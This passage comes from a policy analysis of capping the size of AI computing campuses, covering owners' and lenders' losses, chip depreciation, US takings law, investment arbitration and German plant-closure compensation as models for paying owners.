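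Most of the loss would probably fall on Meta, even though Meta keeps the venture's debt off its balance sheet. IFR's *Hyperion irony* (2026) reports that Meta's auditor accepted that treatment but listed it as a critical audit matter, meaning a difficult judgment that investors should know about. Shin's *The growing financial risks from this AI boom* compares such arrangements with the hidden debts of 2008. The bonds are already risky without a cap. In September 2026 they traded at 94.4 cents on the dollar, which gave PIMCO a paper loss of about $1 billion.

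### Other lenders, tenants and neighbors

CoreWeave, which rents out accelerators, divides the risk differently. It secures each of its large equipment loans with specific customer contracts, and the lenders have first claim on the money from each contract, according to Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *CoreWeave*. But the customer has to pay only if CoreWeave delivers the computing. If a cap stopped delivery, the customer might leave while CoreWeave still owed the lenders. Meta is reportedly the customer behind an $8.5 billion loan of this kind, so it could be free to stop paying CoreWeave but still have to pay at Hyperion. CoreWeave has little room for losses, since the yield on its bonds approached 15% in the autumn.

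An AI laboratory with a long lease might also still owe rent for halls it could not use. If so, it would owe its landlord a large sum while having fewer other sources of income than Meta. Even if it no longer owed rent, it would lose time looking for other capacity.

The local utility could be left with lines and power plants built for 1,000 MW and a customer that now needs only 100 MW. *New York’s Temporary Data Center Moratorium Could Mean Permanent Losses* (Getlen, 2026) reports that Georgia changed its rules in January 2025 so that its main utility can require minimum payments from new customers above 100 MW. These payments put more of the risk on the campus owner. Without such protection, the utility's other customers may have to pay for the unused capacity.

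Local governments would lose tax revenue, although many have already given up part of it to attract the campuses. They would lose few permanent jobs for the size of the investment. Meta expects a little over 500 at Hyperion once construction ends.

### The loss on the example campus

The loss that a rule causes is the value of the campus in its planned use minus its value in the best use the rule still permits:

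loss = value in planned use − value in best permitted use.

Suppose the example campus cost $38 billion and had been open for two years when the cap took effect. If the hardware loses value evenly over six years and the buildings over 20, the hardware would still be worth $17.3 billion and the buildings $10.8 billion, about $28 billion in total. The table uses this accounting value for the planned use, and the discounts in its middle column are assumptions.

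| Treatment | Best permitted use | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Extra monitoring | As planned, with inspection equipment costing 0.1 to 1% of the campus | $0.04–0.4 billion |
| Split into halls | Users pay 5% less, and the owner writes off the network between halls | About $2 billion |
| Inference only, network removed | Users pay 10% less, and the owner writes off the network between racks | About $3.4 billion |
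| International approval of workloads | Between monitoring and inference only | $0.04–3.4 billion |
| Removal, accelerators sold | Smaller sites pay 70% of their accounting value | $11.5 billion |
| Removal, accelerators stored for two years | The accelerators then return to use elsewhere | $14.6 billion |
| Removal, accelerators destroyed | None for the accelerators | $22.4 billion |

Splitting a campus is cheap because the switches and cables between racks account for only 2 to 5% of the hardware cost, or $200,000 to $440,000 per rack, according to Bernstein's June figures. An inference-only rule could cost about $2 billion more than the table shows if half the campus stood empty for a year while the owner looked for new tenants.

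The three removal estimates assume the owner recovers 30% of the value of the nine empty halls, perhaps by using them for ordinary cloud computing. The owner would lose the other 70%, or $6.8 billion, which is more than half of the total loss if the accelerators are sold. Stripping out the halls' power and cooling, as proposed earlier, would make them harder to refill but could cost the owner up to another $2.9 billion.

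The campus's accounting value can differ greatly from what it would have earned. At the rate Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate, the campus brings in $24 billion in its first year. Bernstein estimates that electricity for a gigawatt costs about $1.3 billion a year, even at a high price, and that very few staff are needed. If rents then fell as fast as computing per dollar has historically improved, the campus would be worth about $34 billion after two years, at a 10% discount rate. If rents stayed at their original level, it would be worth about $78 billion. The loss from destroying the accelerators would rise from $22 billion to $28 billion in the first case and $67 billion in the second.

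### How long the chips last

The accounting loss also depends on how many years the owner expects the accelerators to last. In November 2025 the investor Michael Burry accused large cloud companies of overstating how long their equipment would last, which makes current profits look higher by spreading the cost over more years. Earlier that year Amazon cut the assumed life of some servers from six years to five, while Meta extended its to five and a half. Alphabet, Google's parent, still generally uses six, according to Fitzgerald.

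How long the IT equipment lasts makes a large difference to costs. Epoch AI estimates that owning and running a one-gigawatt site costs about $8.5 billion a year. That would rise to about $13 billion if the IT equipment lasted three years and fall to $7 billion if it lasted seven. The next table shows the effect on the example campus, in billions of dollars.

| Chip life | Hardware value after two years | Loss if destroyed | Loss if stored for two years | Loss if sold at 70% |
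|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 8.7 | 14.6 | 14.6 | 9.1 |
| 5 years | 15.6 | 20.8 | 16.2 | 11.0 |
| 6 years | 17.3 | 22.4 | 14.6 | 11.5 |
| 7 years | 18.6 | 23.5 | 13.5 | 11.8 |

If critics such as Burry are right, the accelerators have already lost much of their value, so removing them would cost less than the owners' accounts suggest. If the chips last five years or more, storing them for two years costs less the longer they last, because the idle time is a smaller share of their life.

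Rents in 2026 supported the companies' longer estimates. Customers renewing leases on Hopper accelerators, the generation that includes the H100, agreed to pay up to twice the original rate, according to Observer's *Even Nvidia’s Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang’s Rubin Chips* (2026). The claim comes from Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, who has an interest in showing that its chips hold their value. The higher rates may also reflect a temporary shortage.

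However, an accelerator that still works may not be worth keeping. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that Rubin racks earn 42% more profit per gigawatt than the best Blackwell ones, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Rises Premarket*. An owner short of electricity might therefore replace Blackwell accelerators early. A freeze on H100-equivalents would weaken the incentive to do so.

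### Sunk cost and future losses

The government should decide whether to keep the campus running by comparing what the campus can still contribute with the danger of leaving it in place. The $38 billion already spent is a sunk cost and not in itself a reason to continue, because the comparison would be the same if construction had cost half as much.

Some arguments that mention past spending are really about future costs. An existing campus can provide computing for little more than the price of electricity, whereas a replacement would need new buildings and probably new hardware. If the government shuts the campus down and users still want the service, someone has to pay again for much of what was already built. This is a sound reason to treat an existing campus differently from a planned one. It is weaker if the owner can move the accelerators to smaller sites, and it doesn't apply if the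 government wants to stop the service itself.

Owners' losses could also spread to their lenders in the future. The 26 sites above the cap in Epoch's June series held about 7.3 million H100-equivalents, 4.7 million more than the cap would allow. If those sites resembled the example campus, the owners would lose about $60 billion by selling the excess accelerators or about $117 billion by destroying them. The four largest builders spent $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, so they could probably absorb their share. A company like CoreWeave might not be able to, in which case its lenders would also lose money.

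Investors might worry more about future growth than about the existing sites. The market value of the largest technology companies fell by almost $900 billion after their third-quarter reports because investors disliked the rising cost of AI, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*. Exempting every existing campus from a cap would prevent direct losses at those sites, but the cap could still cause a similar fall by limiting what these companies can build. Google also has $924 billion of purchase commitments, which its suppliers presumably expect it to pay.

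The third argument is that investors who see the government reduce the value of a finished site may trust later rules less and demand a higher return on the next one. Each extra percentage point on a $38 billion campus costs $380 million a year. After New York paused new data centers, the lawyer Nina Roket told Getlen that "if anything is going to halt a deal, it's uncertainty." Higher financing costs for very large campuses are not a strong objection, because a facility cap is meant to discourage them. The concern is more serious for smaller, lawful sites, because a cap that has to fall as algorithms improve could reach them next. A published schedule of reductions would at least let their investors plan.

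### Losses in coal phase-outs

Construction cost is a poor measure of the loss a rule causes. The Swedish company Vattenfall opened the Moorburg coal plant in Hamburg in 2015 at a cost of about €3 billion and ended commercial operation there in 2021 as part of Germany's coal phase-out. By then, competition from other power sources and the price of carbon had made the plant much less profitable, and Vattenfall had already written down much of its value, so the phase-out caused only part of the loss. A fall in computing rents could likewise destroy most of a campus's value before any cap took effect.

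Advance notice also reduces the loss on a coal plant less than it would on an AI campus. The Netherlands decided in 2019 to ban coal power from 2030. That gave the German company RWE about ten years' warning for its plant at Eemshaven, which had opened in 2015. If the plant could have run for 40 years, the ban still shortened its life by 25.

At the example campus, four years' notice would let the original accelerators reach the end of a six-year life. The owner would then lose about $5 billion on the nine surplus halls instead of $22 billion. This is a strong financial argument for an exemption that ends after a few years, provided that the owner may not replace the hardware in the meantime. However, the campus could still carry out a forbidden run during those four years.

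### Building ahead of the rule

Owners could gain a lot by building before the rule takes effect. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a year's delay costs a 100 MW site $543 million. If that figure scales linearly, the owner of a gigawatt site gains about $5.4 billion by opening a year sooner. If opening sooner also secured the five-year exemption, valued above at $4.5 billion, the gain would nearly double.

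Nvidia says its DSX POD, a system its suppliers assemble and test before delivery, can cut deployment at a prepared site from six months to as little as 14 days. A company may therefore soon be able to build halls without accelerators, watch the legislature, and install the accelerators shortly before the deadline. This strengthens the case for the early cutoff date proposed above.

Some builders will respond by making their sites smaller. Brent Gilfedder, another lawyer quoted by Getlen, expects some New York developers to propose sites of 30 to 49 MW to stay below the state's 50 MW threshold. Smaller sites are mostly the intended result of a facility cap.

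Rushed construction would also make the cap harder to pass. Every new campus adds lenders, suppliers and local officials who would lose from the cap, and they can press for a wider exemption even if the economic case for one is weak. Bond yields would indicate whether lenders expected the government to keep to its cutoff date. If they did, they would demand higher yields to finance new campuses above the cap than smaller sites with similar tenants.

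## Who must be compensated and in which court

An owner that loses money because of a cap is not automatically entitled to compensation. In the United States, that depends on the Takings Clause of the Fifth Amendment, which allows the government to take private property for public use if it pays "just compensation." Scher and colleagues mention this power, called eminent domain, as a possible American route to centralizing chips. But eminent domain is expensive, and a government that only wants to make large sites smaller would rather restrict what owners do with their property. American courts treat restricting the use of property quite differently from taking it, even when the owner loses the same amount.

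### Taking the hardware

Claims are strongest when the government takes the property itself. A federal program to support the price of raisins required farmers to hand over part of their crop. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court held that the government must pay when it takes personal property, meaning movable things, just as it must for land, according to SCOTUSblog's *Horne v. Department of Agriculture*. The Court found a taking even though the farmers were entitled to any profit left after the government disposed of their raisins. It also made no difference that the program was meant to make raisin farming more profitable, according to Harvard Law School's *Takings clause applies to physical seizure of personal property* (2015). Although the formal vote was 5–4, eight justices agreed that the government had taken the raisins, and only Justice Sonia Sotomayor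 would have treated the program as a regulation, according to Legal Planet's *Breaking News* (2015).

An order to surrender 360,000 accelerators to a government warehouse or a foreign custodian would look much like the raisin program. A version of international control that required the owner to give other countries a share of the campus's output might too. The government could argue that computing time is different because it is a service, not an object, but requiring an owner to hand over 30% of a campus's output is uncomfortably close to requiring a farmer to hand over 30% of a crop.

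Chief Justice John Roberts accepted in *Horne* that a limit on production might cost a farmer as much as the seizure did, but would still be treated differently under the Constitution. The wording of a removal order therefore matters a great deal. A law that only caps the campus at 100,000 installed H100-equivalents, and lets the owner sell, move or store the rest, resembles a production limit, but it starts to resemble a seizure if it also dictates where the surplus must go.

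Destruction is harder to classify. In a 1920s case that it still cites, the Supreme Court let Virginia order owners to cut down diseased cedar trees, without compensation, to protect nearby apple orchards. But the Federal Circuit, which hears appeals of most money claims against the federal government, ordered compensation when an avian influenza quarantine forced a family to sell healthy birds for slaughter. It reasoned that those birds did not pose the risk the government was trying to remove. Owners would compare their accelerators to the healthy birds, since nobody has used them for a forbidden run. The government would answer that any million accelerators in one place pose the risk, whatever their owner intends. Neither argument is obviously right, and a government that orders destruction should expect to pay compensation.

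### When the land or the chips lose all their value

A regulation can also be a taking if it leaves the owner with no economic use of the land. David Lucas paid $975,000 in 1986 for two beachfront lots in South Carolina, where he planned to build houses. Two years later the state banned building there, and a trial court found that the ban had made the lots worthless and awarded him about $1.2 million. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote for the U.S. Supreme Court in *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992) that forcing an owner to give up all economically beneficial use of land is a taking, however good the state's reasons. The Court sent the case back so that South Carolina could try to show that its existing law had never allowed the houses.

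This rule would rarely help the owner of a campus, because a downsized site still has a working hall, nine usable buildings and a valuable power connection. The owner might argue that the surplus accelerators are separate property that has lost all its value. But Scalia wrote in *Lucas* that an owner of personal property "ought to be aware" that new regulation might make it worthless, "at least if" its only productive use is sale or manufacture for sale. His example was a ban on selling eagle feathers. Accelerators are productive equipment, so the remark doesn't quite fit them, but it suggests that chips may have less protection than land.

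*Lucas* also holds that the government owes nothing if the use was already unlawful under the state's general law of property and nuisance. Scalia's example is a nuclear plant found to sit on an earthquake fault, whose owner could be told to remove it without compensation. Supporters of a facility cap might say the same of a campus found to be capable of training a catastrophic model. But the Court said a legislature cannot establish that a use was already unlawful simply by declaring it harmful. It would look at the degree of danger, the social value of the activity and how easily the danger could be avoided. The Court added that a long and common practice is presumably lawful, though "changed circumstances or new knowledge" can alter that. The government doesn't yet have much of the evidence it would need about what large training runs can do.

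Scalia also considered an owner's claim to compensation stronger if others in the same position may continue the forbidden use. A cap that exempted only some large campuses would give the owners of the rest this argument.

### The barge case

Most restrictions neither seize property nor make it worthless. Courts judge these by weighing three factors, without a set formula, from *Penn Central* (1978), a dispute over a tower that the owner of New York's Grand Central Terminal wanted to build above the station. The factors are the economic impact on the owner, how much the rule interferes with "distinct, investment-backed expectations", and the character of the government's action.

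The most useful precedent for a facility cap is the Federal Circuit's *Maritrans Inc. v. United States* (2003). After the Exxon Valdez oil spill of 1989, Congress required new oil tankers and barges in American waters to have double hulls. It gave existing single-hulled vessels retirement dates based on their size and age, starting in 1995. Owners could keep a vessel in service by adding a second hull. Maritrans had bought its fleet in 1987 for about $240 million, according to the U.S. Court of Federal Claims. Maritrans would have to rebuild or retire about 90% of the vessels, whose useful lives fell from sixty years to between five and twenty-five.

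Maritrans lost. It had sold five barges for nearly what they originally cost, rebuilt two for about $14 million each, and collected $7.8 million in insurance on one damaged in a collision. By the company's own figures, the law had reduced the value of these eight vessels by 13.1%, which the Federal Circuit thought too little to suggest an unfair burden. The law applied to the whole industry and did not force anyone to surrender a vessel, and the barges posed the risk of a spill even when carefully operated.

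Maritrans won on one of the three factors. The Coast Guard had proposed double hulls in 1980 and withdrawn the idea in 1982, so the company could reasonably expect in 1987 to use its barges for their full lives. This did not outweigh the other two factors. AI companies could make a similar argument about campuses planned before anyone proposed a cap, but it might not outweigh the other factors for them either.

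Maritrans also argued that the court should look only at the period after each retirement date, when a single-hulled barge could carry no oil at all. The judges refused to divide the company's ownership in this way. For a campus, the years of income before the cap took effect, and during any exemption, would therefore count against the owner. The economic impact is roughly

share lost = value lost ÷ value before the rule.

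If the example campus is worth about $28 billion when the cap arrives, an inference-only rule that costs the owner $3.4 billion takes 12% of that value, slightly less than Maritrans lost. Removing and selling the accelerators takes 41%. That is a serious loss, but courts have upheld rules that caused larger ones. In 1915 the Supreme Court upheld a Los Angeles ordinance that closed an existing brickyard after the city had grown around it. The owner said his land was worth $800,000 for making bricks and $60,000 for anything else.

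### Inspectors and temporary orders

Monitoring reduces a campus's value only slightly, but it places outsiders inside the building. California once let union organizers onto farms for up to three hours a day on 120 days a year, according to Willamette University (2021). In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that this was a physical taking. Resident inspectors would be at a campus around the clock, about 24 times as many hours a year as California allowed the organizers.

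The decision still allows for inspections. OnLabor's *Property Owners Win Big in Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* explains that a government may demand access in exchange for a benefit if the access is closely connected to the purpose of the rule and roughly proportionate to it. The majority expected most standard health and safety inspections to pass this test. According to Lewis & Clark Law School, Justice Stephen Breyer warned in dissent that the ruling could endanger anything from food inspections to preschool licensing. Roberts replied that the government could make such inspections a condition of permits and licenses, according to Howe's *Court holds that regulation guaranteeing union access*.

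An existing campus has no license to attach the inspection condition to, so the law would have to create one. The owner could then cite *Horne*, where the Court refused to treat permission to sell raisins as a benefit that the government could demand something in return for. Permission to run a large campus is different if the government could apply the cap to the site without paying compensation. An exemption would then be a real benefit, and requiring the owner to admit inspectors in return would be reasonable. If applying the cap would be a taking, the owner would be admitting inspectors to keep a right it already had. A plain cap with time to comply would probably survive, so an inspection condition probably would too.

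Monitoring equipment raises a smaller problem. *Lucas* cites an earlier decision, *Loretto*, in which the Court found a taking because New York made landlords accept cable television equipment that took up at most 1.5 cubic feet. A government camera bolted to a rack looks similar. The Court suggested in *Loretto* that the result might be different if the landlord owned the equipment, so a statute could require campus owners to buy and install approved cameras themselves. Even if a court still found a taking, the government could afford the compensation, since New York had set the usual payment to landlords at one dollar.

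Governments can sometimes restrict land use temporarily without compensating owners. In *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council, Inc. v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002), the U.S. Supreme Court considered a ban on building around Lake Tahoe while planners prepared permanent rules. The 32-month ban did not require compensation, according to the Environmental Law Institute's *Supreme Court Bolsters Land-Use Planning in Historic Property Rights Case* (2002). California Planning & Development Report notes that the length of a delay is one factor among several in deciding whether compensation is due. The dissenting justices counted nearly six years of delay and would have ordered payment.

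A government could rely on this decision to stop training at large sites for a year or two while it wrote a permanent law. But the Court reasoned partly that land recovers its value when a ban ends, which is not true of accelerators. The Tahoe ban lasted 32 months, or 44% of an accelerator's six-year working life, so an order to leave accelerators idle for that long would be closer to a permanent loss than the Tahoe ban was. If the government also took custody of the accelerators, the order would become a seizure, however short.

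### Which options look like seizure

Two wartime cases help show whether international control of a campus would require compensation. In 1943 the federal government took over coal mines to prevent a strike, and the Supreme Court later held that it owed a mine's owner for the losses made while the government ran the business. In 1942 the government had ordered gold mines to close so that their workers and machinery could go to more urgent production. The Court found no taking, because the government had not occupied or used the mines. A foreign manager who runs a campus is like the government in the coal case, while a foreign inspector who can refuse a training run is more like the government in the gold case.

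The table applies these cases to the example campus. No court has ruled on anything like a facility cap, so the last column is an inference. Each percentage is a loss estimated earlier divided by $28 billion.

| Option | Share of value lost | Nearest precedent | Likely treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring as a license condition | 0.1–1.4% | *Cedar Point*, inspection exception | Regulation |
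| Split into halls | 7% | *Maritrans* | Regulation |
| Inference only | 12% | *Maritrans* | Regulation |
| International approval of workloads | 0.1–12% | Gold mines | Regulation |
| Removal, owner free to sell or move the chips | 41% | Brickyard, *Maritrans* | Probably regulation, given time to comply |
| Removal, stored idle on site for two years | 52% | *Tahoe-Sierra* | Uncertain |
| Removal into official custody | At least 52% | *Horne* | Seizure |
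| Compulsory destruction | 80% | Cedar trees or healthy birds | Disputed, nearer to seizure |
| International ownership or operation | Up to 100% | Coal mines | Seizure |

Destruction and foreign custody rank highest by breakout time because they do most to keep hardware out of a later training run, but they are also the measures most likely to require compensation. A government that wants to use them should budget for the payments from the start and use eminent domain openly.

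### Where an American owner would sue

Under the Tucker Act, claims for more than $10,000 against the federal government go to the Court of Federal Claims in Washington, as Maritrans's claim did. Judges decide these cases without a jury, and appeals go to the Federal Circuit. The owner can win money there but generally cannot block the law, so a takings suit would not by itself keep a campus running. If a state enacted the cap, the owner could sue the state's officials or agencies in state court, and in some cases a local government in federal court.

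The owner of a campus with a ten-year exemption would probably have to sue long before the exemption ran out, because the time limit for suing in the Court of Federal Claims is six years. The Federal Circuit decided that Maritrans could sue over seven barges that had not yet reached their retirement dates, because the law had fixed the dates and immediately reduced the vessels' value. It relied on a case in which the city of Raleigh let billboards stay up for five and a half years, and a sign company that waited until the period ended to sue was too late.

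The government owes compensation only to those whose property it takes. During the First World War it requisitioned a steel company's output, and a customer lost its contract to buy steel cheaply. The Supreme Court held that the government had frustrated the contract but had not taken it. At Stargate Abilene, where Oracle owns the accelerators and OpenAI uses them, Oracle would have the clearer claim to payment for seized chips. OpenAI might recover for a lease on the building, if it held one, but probably not for the models it had hoped to train. Lenders with a security interest in the hardware would be in a better position than suppliers who had only expected more orders.

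If the court finds a taking, it normally awards the property's market value on the day of the taking, which excludes most lost business profits. Market value can still be far above accounting value when computing is scarce. International bodies usually have immunity from national courts, so a treaty that transferred a campus to such a body should specify which government pays compensation.

### Foreign owners and investment treaties

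A foreign owner may also be able to seek compensation through investor-state arbitration. More than two thousand investment treaties are in force, and most let investors from one member country bring claims against another, usually before a panel of three arbitrators. The arbitrators can order a payment but rarely try to annul a law. An American company cannot use such a treaty against the United States, which rules out the main owners of the five largest campuses. Foreign investors in those campuses may also be unable to bring a claim, because the United States has no such treaty with Japan, the home of SoftBank, or with China.

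American owners abroad are better protected if the host country has an investment treaty with the United States or with a country where they have a subsidiary. A company can arrange its ownership to gain a treaty's protection, but it has to act early. When Australia planned to require plain cigarette packs, Philip Morris moved its Australian business under a Hong Kong company and sued under Hong Kong's treaty with Australia. In 2015 the arbitrators dismissed the case as an abuse of process because the dispute was already foreseeable when the company reorganized. A campus owner that moved its shares to Singapore or the Netherlands after a government had published a draft cap would risk the same result.

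Investors usually rely on two promises in the treaty. The host government promises not to expropriate their property without compensation, either directly or through measures of equivalent effect. It also promises fair and equitable treatment, a vaguer standard that protects investors against arbitrary conduct and, in many decisions, against the breaking of specific assurances on which they relied. The second promise is the greater risk for a government that attracted a campus with a letter guaranteeing its power supply and permits for twenty years.

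The government's main defence is the police-powers doctrine, under which a non-discriminatory measure taken in good faith to protect the public is generally not an expropriation. Newer American treaties include this doctrine. Their test for indirect expropriation closely follows *Penn Central*, and they add that ordinary public-welfare regulation is expropriation only in rare circumstances. Many treaties also have an exception for essential security, which a government that feared an uncontrolled AI system would invoke.

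States have defeated foreign companies' claims for compensation over public health rules. Philip Morris sought about $22 million from Uruguay over rules that required health warnings on 80% of each cigarette pack and allowed only one version of each brand. The arbitrators rejected the claim in 2016 and ordered the company to pay $7 million toward Uruguay's costs. Methanex, a Canadian company, claimed $970 million from the United States after California banned a gasoline additive made with its product. It lost in 2005 and had to pay about $4 million in costs. Both governments could point to scientific evidence of harm, which would be harder for a government defending a cap on facility size, because the harm the cap is meant to prevent has not yet happened.

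A state that loses can owe a very large sum. Arbitrators try to put the investor in the position it would have been in without the breach, and for a profitable business they often estimate future income and discount it to the present. In 2019 a panel ordered Pakistan to pay about $5.8 billion, including interest, for refusing a mining lease to a company that had spent about $220 million on the project. By this method, the example campus could be worth as much as the $78 billion estimated earlier, nearly three times its accounting value. A tribunal might well choose a lower figure, but no government could count on that.

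### What Germany paid

Germany has closed both nuclear and coal plants early, and its payments show that the final amount can differ greatly from the claim. In 2010 the government extended the lives of the country's reactors by an average of twelve years. A few months later, after the accident at Fukushima, it reversed the extension and shut eight reactors at once. Vattenfall, a Swedish state-owned company, had stakes in two of them. In 2012 it began arbitration under the Energy Charter Treaty, claiming about €4.7 billion plus interest.

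The arbitrators never decided the case. In 2016 Germany's Constitutional Court upheld the nuclear exit but found that the owners deserved something for electricity they had earlier received a right to generate and could no longer produce, and for investments made in the few months when they could rely on the extension. After further litigation, the government settled in March 2021:

| Company | Payment |
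|---|---|
| Vattenfall | €1,425 million |
| RWE | €880 million |
| EnBW | €80 million |
| E.ON | €42.5 million |

Vattenfall received about 30% of its original claim and dropped the arbitration. The settlement covered specific rights that the state had granted and then made useless, not every year that a reactor might have run. A government would face similar claims if it promised campuses a ten-year exemption from a facility cap and then cut it to three, which is a reason to keep the initial exemption short.

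For coal, the German government mostly paid before anyone sued. It agreed to pay up to €2.6 billion to RWE and €1.75 billion to LEAG to close plants that burn lignite, a low-grade coal, and to help with the cost of the associated mines. In return, the companies gave up claims, including claims in arbitration. Owners of hard-coal plants instead bid in auctions for the lowest payment they would accept to close. The first round closed about 4.8 GW, including Vattenfall's Moorburg plant, for €317 million, or roughly €66,000 per MW, when the maximum was €165,000. Owners who waited risked getting less or nothing, because the maximum fell in later rounds and the state could order closures without paying after the last one.

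### Ways to limit the claims

A transition period is the cheapest way for a government to protect itself against compensation claims. It was a large part of why Maritrans lost, and it also helped the Netherlands. RWE claimed €1.4 billion in arbitration over the Dutch ban on coal power from 2030. A court in The Hague ruled in 2022 that the power companies were not entitled to compensation, partly because they could have foreseen such a measure and had years to adapt, and RWE withdrew the arbitration the next year. By the earlier calculation, four years' notice would spare the owner of the example campus most of the loss from destruction, but the campus would have to be monitored or limited to inference during that time.

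Germany's auctions would adapt quite well to accelerators. A government could ask owners to bid for a payment per H100-equivalent removed. The owner of the example campus would lose $11.5 billion by selling 900,000 H100-equivalents and keeping the nearly empty halls, so it should accept anything above about $12,800 each. If the maximum payment fell every six months and a compulsory order followed the final round, owners would have a reason to bid early. The auction needs competing bidders, though, and the six companies that hold most of the capacity above the cap might find it easy to hold out for the maximum.

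Governments can also exclude certain rules from arbitration. The CPTPP, a trade agreement among Pacific countries, lets its members deny investors the right to bring claims over tobacco control. A treaty on AI could do the same for measures that implement a facility cap. It would bind only the countries that joined, so an owner might still bring a claim under an older treaty with a country that had not. Withdrawing from an older treaty can also leave investors protected for years. Italy withdrew from the Energy Charter Treaty in 2016, but the treaty protects existing investments for another twenty years. In 2022 arbitrators ordered Italy to pay a British oil company about €190 million plus interest, though the award was annulled in 2025. The AI treaty should therefore expressly amend the older treaties between its members before any campus has to close.

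The last method is to pay a fixed share of what the owner has not yet recovered:

payment = original cost × (1 − age ÷ working life) − resale value.

On the earlier assumptions, the surplus accelerators at a two-year-old campus have $15.6 billion of accounting value left. If they sell for 70% of that, the payment covers the $4.7 billion shortfall. It falls to zero by the time the chips are six years old. The formula is simple and excludes future profits. But Congress cannot impose it where a court finds a taking, because courts decide what compensation is just, and they use market value as the standard. Congress can still offer the payment. An owner whose claim would probably fail under *Maritrans* may prefer $4.7 billion now to a lawsuit like the one at Lake Tahoe, which California Planning & Development Report says lasted 18 years and ended without compensation.

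### Whether to pay owners who would lose in court

An American government could probably refuse to pay for most of the options in the table, but whether it should is a separate question. The economists Lawrence Blume, Daniel Rubinfeld and Perry Shapiro argued in 1984 that full compensation leads landowners to build too much, because they can ignore the chance that the government will later need the land. The same applies to AI campuses. Suppose a company sees a 20% chance that a cap will force it to scrap nine-tenths of its accelerators two years after opening. Without compensation, the expected loss is about $4.5 billion, and a campus with a thin margin will not be built, or will be built as several smaller ones. With full compensation, the company can ignore the risk, and taxpayers in effect insure the sites that the cap is meant to prevent.

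Others worry that owners will block any agreement that ruins them. A treaty needs the votes of two-thirds of the United States Senate, so owners could block one by winning over a little more than a third of the senators. Germany's payments to lignite companies are some evidence for this view, since they secured the companies' acceptance as well as the closures.

An agreement can pass without compensation. The Senate approved the Montreal Protocol, which restricted chemicals that damage the ozone layer, by 83 votes to none in 1988, and Congress then taxed the producers instead of compensating them. The double-hull law passed without a fund for barge owners. In both cases the industry could go on selling a similar product after a transition. An AI company under a facility cap could do the same from sites below the limit, so it is more like a barge owner than the owner of a lignite mine that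 has no other use.

The argument about incentives applies only to decisions that owners have yet to make. Paying for accelerators installed after the government proposes a cap can encourage companies to buy more, but paying for those bought earlier cannot, unless companies take it as a sign that the government will pay again. The date the government publishes its proposal is therefore the natural dividing line for compensation, as it is for the exemption. Owners who bought before that date could receive the depreciated amount if they remove the hardware on schedule and give up their claims. Those who bought later would receive only what a court orders, and their expectations would count for little under *Penn Central* because they built with notice of the proposal.
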